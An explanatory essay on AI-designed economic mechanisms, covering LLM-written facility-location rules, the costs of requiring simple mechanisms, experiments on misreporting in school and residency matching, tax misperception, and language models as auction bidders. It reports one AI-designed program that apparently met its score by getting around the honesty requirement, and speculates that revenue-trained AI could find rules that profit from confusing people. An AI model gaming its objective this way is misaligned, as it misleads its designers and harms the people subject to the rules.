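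*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to deciding where to put public facilities. Suppose a council asks the residents of a street where they live and builds a clinic at the average address. Someone near one end can pull the clinic closer by claiming to live farther out. If the council chooses the middle resident's address instead, nobody can gain by lying. Good rules for placing several clinics are harder to find.

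Thach and colleagues compared their programs with simple human rules and with neural networks. The gain depended heavily on the problem. In one test, one of five residents counted five times as much as each of the others. With one clinic, the AI-designed program did no better than the best human rule. With two clinics, its average distance was 25% lower than the best human rule's and 3% lower than the best network's. When all five residents counted equally, the gain over the best human rule for two clinics was only 0.3%.

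For four clinics and equal residents, the AI's program halved the average distance, but probably by getting around the honesty requirement rather than meeting it in a better way. The score allowed small gains from lying, and the measured regret was above zero. The program's average distance was also identical to that of the best placement that ignores lying.

The language model described its best program for two clinics and five residents as "a hybrid mechanism that combines elements of clustering and optimization", which would tell a resident very little. The code is clearer. It divides the residents into a left half and a right half and puts a clinic at the weighted middle of each. This is strategy-proof for the five residents in the test, but by reading the code, Thach and colleagues also found an example with six where it fails.

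In one example, people live at blocks 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and each of the first three counts five times as much as each of the others. If everyone is honest, the two clinics go to blocks 1 and 12, so the person at block 10 has to travel two blocks. If that person claims to live at 11.5, they move into the right half, where their extra weight brings the clinic to 11.5, and they travel only a block and a half. Thach and colleagues note that nobody could check a neural network this way, even if its measured regret were zero.

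*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes moving from code to rules written in ordinary language. One language model would look for ways to exploit the rules, and its findings would guide revisions to the text. These rules would be easier for participants to read than Python, but harder to test on thousands of cases, because people can interpret the same sentence differently.

### From experiments to real institutions

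Most of these gains come from simulations or small games with a score researchers chose in advance. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* observes that automated design has mainly assumed that participants have clearly defined goals, a limited set of actions and a fairly stable environment. An online auction can come close to meeting those conditions, but a school system doesn't, because parents move house, lobby the board and disagree about what schools are for.

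Human data helps, but Tacchetti and colleagues note that a designer needs to know how people would behave under a new rule and can only observe how they behave under existing ones. Models that imitate past behaviour also miss sudden collective changes, such as the jump in demand for telephones once enough people owned one. People who know that their choices will be used to train the next rule may also change those choices to influence it. For example, families who expected a network to learn from their school lists might list schools strategically this year, even if an honest list were the best way to get a good place now.

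Choosing the score an AI is trained to maximize is a political decision as well as a technical one. Koster and colleagues' AI was trained to win majority votes among four players, three of whom were usually poorer than the fourth. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that majority voting can override legitimate minority views, and that counting votes leaves out the discussion and representation that democracies depend on.

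Among institutions in use, AI-designed rules are most likely to be found in online commerce. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to redesign how the Chinese shopping site Taobao matches sellers with buyers' searches and how the search engine Baidu sells advertising, according to the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*. Some sellers and advertisers may already be subject to rules that an AI helped to design. But Kong and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the opacity of neural auctions was holding back their adoption for high-stakes transactions.

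There is no comparable evidence that an AI-designed rule sets any country's taxes, counts its votes or assigns its school places. Zheng and colleagues said in 2022 that the taxes their AI designed were not ready for real use, and Tacchetti and colleagues said in 2025 that researchers in the field generally thought the same of their own designs.

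## What a simplicity requirement costs

For some problems, a government that allowed only simple mechanisms would lose little or nothing by excluding complicated ones. For others, theorists have proved that no simple rule can guarantee even a small fraction of the best result. The loss also depends on what "simple" means, because limiting the number of options sacrifices something different from requiring that everyone can see their best choice.

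### Selling a single item

Suppose two bidders each value an item at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a second-price auction, the seller receives the lower of the two values. Two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three parts that are equally long on average, so the lower value averages 1/3, which is the seller's expected revenue.

The seller can earn more by setting a reserve price, below which the item stays unsold. Myerson's formula puts the best reserve at 1/2, which gives these possibilities:

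| Bidders' values | Chance | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One above 1/2, one below | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the price is the lower of two random points between 1/2 and 1, which averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, and no auction with these two bidders can earn more.

But the seller could drop the reserve and find a third bidder. Three random points divide the line into four parts that are equal on average, and the price is the middle point, which averages 1/2. So the plain auction with three bidders earns more on average than the best possible auction with two.

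Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that this holds generally. In Hartline and Roughgarden's (2009) statement of the theorem, a seller does better by recruiting one more bidder and running a plain second-price auction than by running the optimal auction without that bidder. The theorem assumes that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution and that Myerson's score rises with a bidder's value.

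With the plain auction, the seller also doesn't need to know what bidders are likely to pay. With two bidders, a reserve of 0.8 would earn only about 0.29, which is less than the auction would earn with no reserve.

The theorem can fail when bidders differ or when some can't win together. Hartline and Roughgarden prove weaker guarantees for these cases in *Simple versus Optimal Mechanisms*. If very high values are rare enough, a version of the second-price auction with a separate reserve for each bidder earns at least half of the best possible revenue. If the seller instead finds a matching rival for every bidder, an auction with no reserves earns at least 33% of the best possible revenue. These are worst cases, and the usual loss may be much smaller. For example, Liu and colleagues' readable programs matched the human-designed optimum in their two-bidder auction.

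### Selling several goods

Simple pricing can earn much less when a seller has more than one good. Suppose a gallery sells a print and a painting. Of every 101 visitors, 100 would pay $1 for the print and nothing for the painting, and one would pay $100 for the painting and nothing for the print. The gallery earns at most $1 per visitor if it sells the two only as a pair, but $1.98 per visitor if it sells the print for $1 and the painting for $100.

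This example is adapted from Hart and Nisan's *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013), which measures the complexity of a pricing scheme by its menu size, the number of outcomes a buyer can choose apart from buying nothing. An outcome can be a lottery, such as a 60% chance of the painting for $30. Lotteries help a seller separate keen buyers from lukewarm ones, because a lukewarm buyer may accept a cheap chance while a keen one pays much more for certainty.

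If a buyer's values for two goods are independent, pricing each good separately guarantees at least 62% of the maximum possible revenue. Earning the maximum may require a menu with infinitely many options, but *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (2017) cites a proof that a finite menu can come as close to the maximum as the seller likes.

The guarantee disappears if the values are correlated. Hart and Nisan prove that, for any limit on menu size, there is some pattern of values for which the best menu within the limit earns less than 1% of what an unlimited menu would earn. The same is true of any other percentage above zero.

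This argument against simplicity depends on buyers' values varying enormously. If every value lies between a fixed minimum above zero and a fixed maximum, a menu of moderate size earns close to the best possible revenue from two goods.

A large menu can also be easy to understand. A shop that sells 30 goods separately offers more than a billion baskets, but customers need to read only 30 prices. Choosing once from a menu meets even Pycia and Troyan's strictest standard of simplicity, however the seller computed the menu. Hart and Nisan's theorem is therefore an argument against legally limiting the number of options, but not against requiring that people can see their best choice.

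Sellers may have their own reasons to keep designs simple. *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* warns that complicated optimal designs may go largely unused, like the Vickrey auction for many items, which sellers very rarely use even though it is efficient in theory.

### Schools and votes

School districts would have to give up more than someone selling a single item if honesty were required to be the obvious best choice. Li proved that top trading cycles can't generally meet this standard, and an example with three students shows why.

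Suppose Ruth has top priority at Ash, Omar at Birch and Jane at Cedar, but each prefers both of the other schools to the one where they have priority. No matter how the district runs the procedure, one student has to be the first to reveal which of those other two schools they like better. Suppose Ruth is first, and she prefers Birch to Cedar.

- If Ruth honestly says Birch, the worst that can happen is that Omar wants Cedar and Jane wants Birch. Omar and Jane trade, and Ruth is left with Ash, her last choice.
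- If Ruth falsely says Cedar, the best that can happen is that Jane wants Ash. Ruth and Jane trade, and Ruth gets Cedar, her second choice.

Honesty is Ruth's best strategy, but not obviously so, because the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty. If Omar and Jane trade with each other, Ruth ends up in Ash even if she lies. If Jane wants Ash, Ruth would get into Birch by being honest. But Ruth can see that honesty is best only by working through what the others might want. The same argument applies if Omar or Jane has to answer first, so no redesign of the questions can avoid the problem.

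*Obviously Strategy-Proof Implementation of Top Trading Cycles* (Troyan, 2019) identifies exactly when a district could avoid this cost, and concludes that the condition is unlikely to hold in most applications. It requires that no three people each outrank the other two at a different school (*Simple dominance of fixed priority top trading cycles*, 2022). A city that gives priority to families living near each school will almost certainly break that condition.

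Deferred acceptance has the same problem. *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) proves that no procedure can both guarantee a stable assignment and make honesty obviously best, unless the schools' priorities are sufficiently alike. If every school ranks students in the same order, for instance, the district can let students choose in that order. But in a large system with random priorities, honesty would almost certainly be obviously best for at most two students.

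A law requiring obvious strategy-proofness would force New York and most other cities to abandon their current school-assignment procedure. According to *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, letting people choose one at a time in random order is effectively the only obviously strategy-proof procedure that is also efficient and treats everyone alike. That procedure ignores school priorities, so a child could lose a place at a sibling's school.

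Such a law might not target the rules that parents find hardest. *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (2020) suggests that deferred acceptance is more strategically complex than top trading cycles, but Che and colleagues report that school systems find top trading cycles hard to explain. Requiring a clear explanation, such as Gonczarowski and colleagues' menu description, would sacrifice far less than banning either procedure.

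Even ordinary strategy-proofness, which means that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, severely limits the choice of voting rules. If any of three or more options could win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules that don't use chance are dictatorships, in which one person decides. Better rules exist when preferences follow a simple pattern, as when residents of a street each want a clinic close to home. Otherwise, a law requiring strategy-proofness would rule out democratic voting.

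*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) proposes a looser standard that avoids this. People may need to estimate what others want, but never what others believe. Li gives the example of a committee whose chair picks two options for a head-to-head vote while the members submit their rankings. The members do best by ranking honestly. The chair has to think about what the members want, but everyone can influence the result.

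### Auctions of several items

Suppose ten people are bidding for ten paintings. Each wants a different painting, which is worth $1,000 to them, and places no value on the others. Giving everyone the painting they want creates $10,000 of value. A clock auction that sells all ten as a single lot is obviously strategy-proof, but one person wins every painting, so the total value is only $1,000.

Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proves that with m items and n bidders, an obviously strategy-proof auction that doesn't use chance can guarantee at most 1 divided by the smaller of m and n of the possible value, or 10% in this example. The result assumes that the auction never pays bidders or leaves them worse off for taking part. It holds even if each bidder wants only one item, or if a set of items is always worth the sum of the items' separate values. In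 both cases, a Vickrey auction is easy to compute and achieves the full value if bidders bid honestly.

Ron also finds an exception, where every item is worth $0, $10 or $20 to each bidder and a set is worth the sum of its items. The auctioneer can price each item at $10 and hold two rounds. Bidders first take the items they value at $20, then the leftovers they value at $10. This achieves the full possible value, and honesty is obviously best because bidders profit only from the $20 items.

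The 10% figure is a worst case, so a typical auction wouldn't necessarily waste 90% of the value. In simulations, for example, the US incentive auction came close to the efficient choice of stations.

Chance can improve the guarantee considerably. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, trace the difficulty to the first bidder who has to answer, since the auction knows nothing yet about the others. Ruth faced the same difficulty in the school example. Their solution is to learn prices from a random sample of bidders. A simple version works as follows:

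1. The auctioneer flips a coin for each bidder. Those who get heads say what each item is worth to them but can't buy anything, so they have no reason to lie.
2. The highest value they report for each item becomes its price.
3. The remaining bidders take turns to buy whatever they want at those prices.

The bidder who values an item most is certain to get it if their coin lands tails and the runner-up's lands heads, which happens a quarter of the time. So if a set of items is always worth the sum of its parts, this auction achieves at least 25% of the possible value on average, however many items and bidders there are.

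Ron and Schoepflin guarantee about 37% of the possible value when each bidder wants only one item. They also prove that no obviously strategy-proof auction can guarantee more than 87.5% in either setting, even if it uses randomness. For identical items that bidders want in fixed quantities, their guarantee is only 1/400. The method also reduces fairness, because a coin flip excludes about half of the bidders in the simple version and, as Ron and Schoepflin acknowledge, people may find it difficult to verify that a draw was random.

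### Dividing work without money

Simple choices look better in a problem many employers face. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) considers a hospital that knows how well each doctor handles each type of case, but not which cases the doctors would rather avoid. The hospital wants to reassign cases without changing anyone's pay, and every doctor may keep their current workload.

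Valenzuela-Stookey proves that if the hospital could gain by giving doctors a choice under any mechanism, it could generally also gain under an obviously strategy-proof one. Each doctor picks a direction in which to change their workload, and the hospital decides how far to go. Suppose a doctor has these options:

- take one more complex case for every two routine cases dropped
- drop one complex case for every three routine cases added
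- change nothing

A doctor who finds a complex case less than twice as tiring as a routine one should take more complex cases. A doctor who finds it more than three times as tiring should drop some, and anyone in between should change nothing. A doctor who chooses correctly will at worst keep the current workload, and no other choice can lead to a better one. The menu never needs more options than the number of case types plus one.

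The hospital could use a neural network to decide how far to move doctors, since they don't need to know how it makes that decision. Supporters of simple choices backed by complex computation hope for this arrangement. But the theorem shows only that a simple rule can capture some of the gain, not how much more a complicated rule could achieve, and finding the best simple rule is itself a hard computing problem.

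### When people make mistakes

Most of these comparisons assume that people play every mechanism optimally. If people make more mistakes under a complicated mechanism, as bidders do in sealed second-price auctions, its real advantage over a simpler one is smaller than the comparisons suggest.

Modest error rates can cancel a large gain. The imagined neural network for New York raised the share of applicants who got their first choice by five percentage points. Suppose it also leads an extra fifth of families to misreport their preferences, and this lowers each family's chance of getting the school they most want by 25 percentage points. If nobody else benefits from their mistakes, the overall share falls by five points, which cancels the network's gain.

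This objection is weak when a rule is complicated but the choice people face is obvious, as in the hospital example, or when reliable software chooses for them. Mistakes also don't always hurt the designer. Someone who bids too much in a second-price auction can raise the price another bidder pays, which benefits the seller.

### When confusion pays

Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, develop that point into an argument against simplicity. They assume that people avoid obviously bad strategies but might pick any other, and show that a designer can still do better with a confusing mechanism than with a simple one. (Jiangtao Li is a different economist from Shengwu Li, who defined obvious strategy-proofness.)

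Their main example is a trading platform, here with the amounts multiplied by 30. Ruth and Omar can each buy or sell one share, which is worth $0 or $20 to Ruth and $10 or $30 to Omar. The buyer pays the platform a $10 fee on top of the price. The platform's best obviously strategy-proof rule is to ask Ruth whether she will sell for $0 and, if she refuses, to ask Omar whether he will sell for $10. Both refuse when the share is worth $20 to Ruth and $30 to Omar, which is 40% of the time. They trade the other 60% of the time, so the platform earns $6 on average.

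Now suppose the platform also asks Ruth, at the end, whether she will sell for $20. Then a trade always happens, and the platform earns $10 each time. But if the share is worth nothing to Ruth, she no longer has an obvious best choice. Refusing the opening offer might let her sell for $20 later, or it might leave her paying $20, including the fee, for a share she doesn't want. With the probabilities in the example, refusing loses her $12 on average.

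The extra question benefits only the platform, which takes all of the $10 of value created by each trade the question adds.

Other examples are more openly exploitative. A seller could let bidders in a clock auction jump to a higher price, which never helps them but sometimes raises the seller's revenue. Or the seller could offer a bet on a coin that almost always lands tails, where heads pays a huge sum and tails costs the same sum. People who look only at the best and worst results can't rule the bet out. Li and Dworczak accept that such a crude offer may seem unlikely to work, but note that sellers often present customers with unattractive options, hoping some will choose them.

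A confusing rule can also help a designer who wants a fairer outcome. Suppose Ruth and Omar have to choose one restaurant, Thai, Greek or Mexican, and the designer cares most about whoever ends up less happy. The best obviously strategy-proof rule lets one of them decide. Under Li and Dworczak's alternative, Ruth can pick Thai, pick Greek, or let Omar choose between Thai and Mexican. She is confused only if she ranks Mexican first, Greek second and Thai last, because she must then either settle for Greek or let Omar choose between her favorite and her last choice. Whichever she does, this rule does better on average by the designer's standard than letting one person decide, and it gives Omar some say.

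So the argument supports complexity in general only for people who accept whatever goal the designer chooses. A city council might confuse a few voters to give more people influence, but a company might use confusion to take its customers' money. When selling one item, neither would lose much by keeping the auction simple, because Li and Dworczak show that under standard conditions no confusing auction is certain to earn more than the best simple one.

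An AI could find exploitative rules without anyone intending it to. Koster and colleagues trained their AI on imitations of real players, including their mistakes. If a company used the same method but rewarded revenue instead of votes, the AI would score higher whenever it found an option that made money by confusing people. One safeguard would be to require that any option a confused person might reasonably pick leave them at least as well off as staying out. Li and Dworczak prove that under this condition, no confusing rule for the trading platform is certain to beat the simple one.

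## Whether people act well under rules they do not understand

Comparisons between simple and complicated rules usually assume that people find their best strategy and follow it. Economists have tested this assumption with strategy-proof mechanisms, where no one can gain by reporting dishonestly, so anyone who does so seems to have made a mistake. Many people report dishonestly even when their careers depend on the result, and teaching them how the rule works helps surprisingly little.

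### Bidding in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether bidders are honest, because nobody else knows what the item is worth to them. In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin avoided this problem by using an imaginary prize. They told each subject what the prize was worth to that subject, and paid the winner that amount in cash, minus the price. They assigned subjects at random to clock auctions or sealed second-price auctions, and had them play 30 times.

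If everyone bids honestly, the price in both kinds of auction equals the second-highest value. Li reports that this happened in 76% of the clock auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones. People in the sealed auctions tended to bid too much, and prices were still far from the second-highest value after 30 rounds. Several later experiments found the same difference.

Obvious strategy-proofness, which the clock auction has and the sealed auction lacks, may not be the main reason people do better with a clock. Zhang discusses a 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch that included a hybrid of the two. Bidders submitted a sealed bid, then watched a rising clock that dropped them out when the price reached their bid. They couldn't change their bids while the clock ran, so the hybrid was no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed auction.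 Yet it removed about half of the difference in mistakes between the sealed auction and a full clock auction. Letting bidders decide as the price rose, which makes a clock auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only another 12%, an effect that was not statistically significant. Showing bidders when their rivals quit accounted for almost 40%.

People bid better when they watch the clock, which fits Zhang's suggestion that the clock prompts them to compare neighbouring bids. Or they may learn from their mistakes as they watch it round after round. Zhang has designed a further experiment but has not yet run it. If either explanation is right, a designer could prevent many mistakes by changing how an auction looks without changing its rules.

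### Taking turns and handing in lists

Li's 2017 experiment included a game in which groups of four people shared out four prizes. In one version, they took turns picking from whatever was left, and 93% of games ended as theory predicted. In the other, they submitted ranked lists and a computer applied the same procedure, and only 64% of games ended as predicted.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, reanalyzed the lists from that experiment. Each prize was worth the same to everyone, so an honest list ranked the prizes by value, but nearly 30% of lists didn't. Before making their lists, people received a strong hint about how early they would choose. Those who expected to choose late were much more likely to misreport, although honesty was their best strategy too.

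### When careers depend on the list

Laboratory subjects play for small sums and have only minutes to learn the rules, whereas American medical graduates are choosing where to begin their careers and have months to prepare and plenty of advice. The program that matches them to hospitals uses a version of deferred acceptance, and almost none of them can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students from 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. About 17% said their list didn't match their true preferences, but only 5% said they had been strategic and only two people thought they had made a mistake. Most of the rest gave other reasons, often family or location. These people may have ranked honestly but taken "true preferences" to mean their opinion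 of the hospitals alone.

An experiment avoids that ambiguity. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task for money just after they had taken part in the real match, and 23% misreported their preferences. In a smaller survey at one medical school, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, found that 63% of the 140 students who replied expected their competitiveness to influence their list at least moderately. It shouldn't influence the list at all, but these students had not yet had to make one.

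The clearest evidence from real decisions comes from Israel, where graduate programs in psychology adopted a form of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programs offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. Scholarships for master's students ranged from about $2,000 to more than $23,000 a year. They were prestigious and came with no conditions, so hardly anyone could have preferred the same place without one. But 137 of the 704 lists that Hassidim and colleagues could check (19.5%) either ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one.

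The organisers had tried hard to prevent this. In every email and letter, they told applicants to rank honestly. Their website had answers to questions about strategy, applicants who asked could watch a lecture on the procedure, and a warning appeared if someone ranked only some of the places in a program. In a survey after the first year, respondents answered a question about whether it helped to favour programs where one had a better chance of getting in. The question included the organisers' statement that it didn't, yet 18% of respondents thought it did. Another 21% knew that it didn't but couldn't explain why.

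In Hungary, college applicants can list the same course both with and without a tuition waiver, with no downside. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% did not list the waiver option. *Leveraging Uncertainty* (2024) cites similar findings from Australia.

### Who makes mistakes and what they lose

Weaker applicants make more of these mistakes. In Israel, applicants no program was willing to accept were twice as likely to misreport in this obvious way. Among the American medical students Rees-Jones surveyed, strategic misreporting was more common among those who performed worse academically and those who applied to more competitive specialties. It was also more common among men (7%) than women (4%).

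Competition seems to cause some of the mistakes. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2024) found that Hungarian applicants gave up more waivers when waivers became harder to get. People seem to treat the list as a bet on where they can get in. That would make sense under immediate acceptance, Boston's old procedure, but not under deferred acceptance.

Most of the mistakes cost nothing, because the applicant wouldn't have won the scholarship anyway. In Hungary, between 12.3% and 18.7% of the applicants who gave up a waiver would have received it. These applicants, between 1% and 2% of all applicants, lost $6,600 on average. The invented New York example, which assumed that misreporting would lower a family's chance of its favourite school by 25 percentage points, looks somewhat pessimistic by comparison. But the Hungarian figure covers only one easily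 visible mistake. An applicant who ranked a safe course above one they preferred could have lost more, and their list wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The losses sometimes fall on better-off people. An earlier version of the Hungarian study, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2017), found that costly mistakes moved tuition waivers from students of higher socioeconomic status to those of lower status. The mistakes also increased the number of people who went to college, because a student who pays for a place leaves a waiver for someone else.

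### Confusion or fear of disappointment

Some people who fully understand the rule may still choose to misreport their preferences. In 2022, Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin proposed that these people may be protecting themselves from disappointment. Someone who lists a scholarship starts to hope for it, and losing something you hoped for can hurt more than an unexpected win pleases you, a tendency economists call loss aversion.

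Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of a scholarship that is worth 100 points of happiness. Listing it is worth 10 points on average, before counting any feelings about the result. The applicant's feelings depend on how the result compares with what they expected:

- They win 10% of the time, and had given themselves a 90% chance of losing. The pleasant surprise is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 points on average.
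- They lose 90% of the time, and had given themselves a 10% chance of winning. The disappointment is also 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 points, but if disappointments weigh two and a half times as much as pleasant surprises, it costs 22.5.

The total is 10 + 9 − 22.5 = −3.5, so this applicant is happier leaving the scholarship off the list. With a 50% chance of winning, the total would be 50 + 25 − 62.5 = 12.5, and the applicant would be happier listing it. With these numbers, listing is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above one in three.

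This theory predicts that people with poor chances will misreport most, as they do in Israel and Hungary. Confusion would produce the same pattern, because people who think that the list is a bet will aim lower when their chances are poor. Li's experiment with four prizes doesn't separate the two explanations either, because people who pick from what is left don't have to reason about the order and also have no time to build up hopes.

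Three kinds of evidence could separate the explanations, one of which is the pattern of the lists. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) proves that loss aversion can make a dishonest list the best choice only if the list has a particular form, so researchers can attribute other dishonest lists to something else.

Under deferred acceptance, anyone with top priority for their favourite option is certain to get it by listing it first, so fear of disappointment can hardly explain why they would fail to do so. In an experiment reported in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024), people failed to put their most valuable prize first in 40% of all rounds, and in 34% of the rounds where they had top priority for it.

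Finally, researchers can ask people what they believe. Someone who is only avoiding disappointment should still know which list would earn the most money. When Gonczarowski and colleagues asked five questions about this, more than half of the people who had learned the steps of deferred acceptance got all five wrong. In Israel, the most common reasons people gave for obvious misreporting were that their chances were slim and that they wanted to improve their odds of admission. The first reason is consistent with either avoiding disappointment or misunderstanding the rules, but the second is clearly a misunderstanding.

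Confusion therefore seems to explain much of the dishonest play, at least in the laboratory. Loss aversion may matter more when people are choosing a career than when they are playing for $10. A better explanation of the rules would help people who are confused, but not someone who understands the rules and is afraid of being disappointed. That person might do better if people took turns choosing.

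### What a better explanation achieves

The same experiment provides the best evidence on whether explanations work. Gonczarowski and colleagues recruited 542 people, about half online and half at Cornell University. Each person played ten rounds against three computer players for four cash prizes, which were assigned by deferred acceptance. Before playing, each person received one of five descriptions of the rule. One group was told almost nothing, and the other four also got detailed training. None of the descriptions explained how to rank the prizes. After playing, everyone took an 18-question test of whether they understood that honest ranking was best.

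Two of the descriptions presented the rule as a menu, from which you get the prize you ranked highest. One of these explained how to work out the menu, and the other stated only that the menu didn't depend on your ranking.

| What people learned | Average test score | Rounds with an honest list |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The usual steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| The menu, with the steps for working it out | 58% | 50% |
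| A textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| The menu, without the steps | 71% | 59% |

After training, 76% of those who studied the usual description could calculate a whole assignment without a mistake on their first attempt. But they hardly did better on the test than people who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description, which left out the calculations, worked best. Adding the calculations to it lowered the average score from 71% to 58%, perhaps because the details distracted people from the important point.

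Better understanding did not lead to much better play on average. Even with the best description, people submitted dishonest lists in 41% of rounds. Understanding seems to help only above a threshold. People who scored below about 75% on the test ranked honestly about half the time, whether their score was low or middling, while most of those who scored higher did so in 80% to 100% of rounds. This doesn't prove that understanding caused the better play, since quick learners might do well at both. But if people have to understand the point almost completely before they act on it, that may explain why a slightly clearer leaflet achieves so little.

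The most common dishonest list swapped the first and second prizes. Zhang's approach suggests a way to explain why this is a mistake. Swapping two neighbouring entries matters only if you could get either prize but nothing you ranked higher, and then the swap gets you the one you like less. A school district could tell parents this in one sentence, although researchers would need to test whether the explanation works.

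These results support the argument for giving people simple choices even when the computation behind them is complex. If people play about equally well whether or not they know the steps, replacing those steps with a neural network might not lead to many more mistakes, provided the network is strategy-proof and people are told the one fact they need. But the subjects had little reason to suspect the experimenters of lying about the rule, and parents may trust a school board less. A busy parent reading a leaflet would also probably learn less than the subjects did, since the sessions with the best description took about 40 minutes, including play, and the descriptions helped people recruited online less than they helped Cornell students.

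A district could also tell parents to rank honestly without giving the explanation. The Israeli organisers repeatedly told applicants to rank honestly, and about a fifth of the lists that could be checked were still dishonest. Advice from other applicants may be worse. Rees-Jones cites an experiment in which participants could pass advice to later ones, and honest reporting became less common over time.

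### Taxes that people misread

People have to work out what a tax schedule rewards, even though they have no opponents to outguess. Johannes Abeler and Simon Jäger tested how complexity affects this in *Complex Tax Incentives* (2015). They paid subjects per piece of work and taxed them under either a simple system or a complex one. The amount of work that earned the most after tax was the same in both. When the experimenters introduced new taxes, subjects under the complex system adjusted their output too little, and some ignored the new taxes entirely. They were as likely to ignore a large change as a small one.

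In *Measuring "Schmeduling"* (2020), Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky paid Americans for accurate estimates of how much federal income tax someone would owe at various incomes. They concluded that about 43% of people use their average rate, the share of their income that goes to tax, as if it were the rate on their next dollar.

This mistake can ruin a carefully designed schedule. Suppose a government wants people who earn about $60,000 to take on more work, and an AI recommends replacing a flat 40% tax with two brackets:

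- 40% on the first $50,000
- 20% on anything above that

Ruth earns $60,000. She pays $20,000 on the first bracket and $2,000 on the second, so her average rate is about 37%. A client offers her an extra project for $5,000, which she would accept if she could keep at least $3,500. She would keep $4,000, because the tax on the extra income is 20%. But if she applies her average rate, she thinks she would keep about $3,170, and turns the project down.

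Under the flat tax, Ruth would have paid $24,000 and also turned the project down, since she would have kept only $3,000 from it. The government therefore collects $2,000 less from Ruth under the new schedule, and she does no more work. The AI's calculation would have been correct for a taxpayer who read the schedule properly.

The schedule that *The AI Economist* produced for four simulated workers had the same weakness, because its rates fell sharply above 160 coins. The simulated workers had plenty of practice responding to it, whereas a real taxpayer might see a new schedule once a year. The American evidence suggests many people who could calculate their total tax would still get the rate on their next dollar wrong.

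When rates rise with income, the same mistake can benefit the government. Suppose the tax is 10% on the first $40,000 and 50% above that. Someone earning $50,000 pays $9,000, an average of 18%, and may take on extra work expecting to keep $82 of the next $100, when they will keep only $50. An AI that learned from real taxpayers and tried to maximise revenue could discover that steep rates raise the most money when people misread them. Showing each household how much it would keep of its next $100 would prevent the mistake in both cases.

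### Language models as advisers

People could avoid many of these mistakes by letting an AI assistant bid or rank for them, if the assistant doesn't make mistakes of its own. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four language models as bidders in auctions with three participants and values from $0 to $49. All four bid too low in sealed second-price auctions, whereas people usually bid too high. All four came closer to honest bidding with a clock:

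| Model | Average bid below value, sealed auction | Average bid below value, clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid just below the item's value to leave some profit. That makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but not in a second-price auction. The clock auction didn't show when rivals quit, so the models can't have improved by learning from their exits.

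The models also put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, on average, when ranking them under deferred acceptance. A short explanation that a rejection only sends an application on to the next school cut this to 0.2%. Asking the models to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%, mostly because the extra reasoning led GPT-4o and Gemma to depart from their true preferences more often.

The explanations the models gave were a poor guide to how well the models played. Telling them that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, reduced their average error in the sealed auction from $3.20 to $1.95, although this result is less certain after correcting for the number of prompts Zhu and colleagues tried. None of the 600 plans the models wrote after that hint repeated its reasoning. Asking them to consider the worst case made them write about worst cases much more often but did not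 detectably improve their bids overall. A family that judged an AI adviser by how well it explained itself could therefore choose a bad one.

Zhu and colleagues also tested four more capable models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and a larger version of GPT-5. Given the standard description of a sealed auction, the four models' bids were on average within three cents of the item's value. When the description instead said that other people's bids set a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from nothing to about $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the GPT-5 models were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 5 had often worked out the correct formula for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bid.

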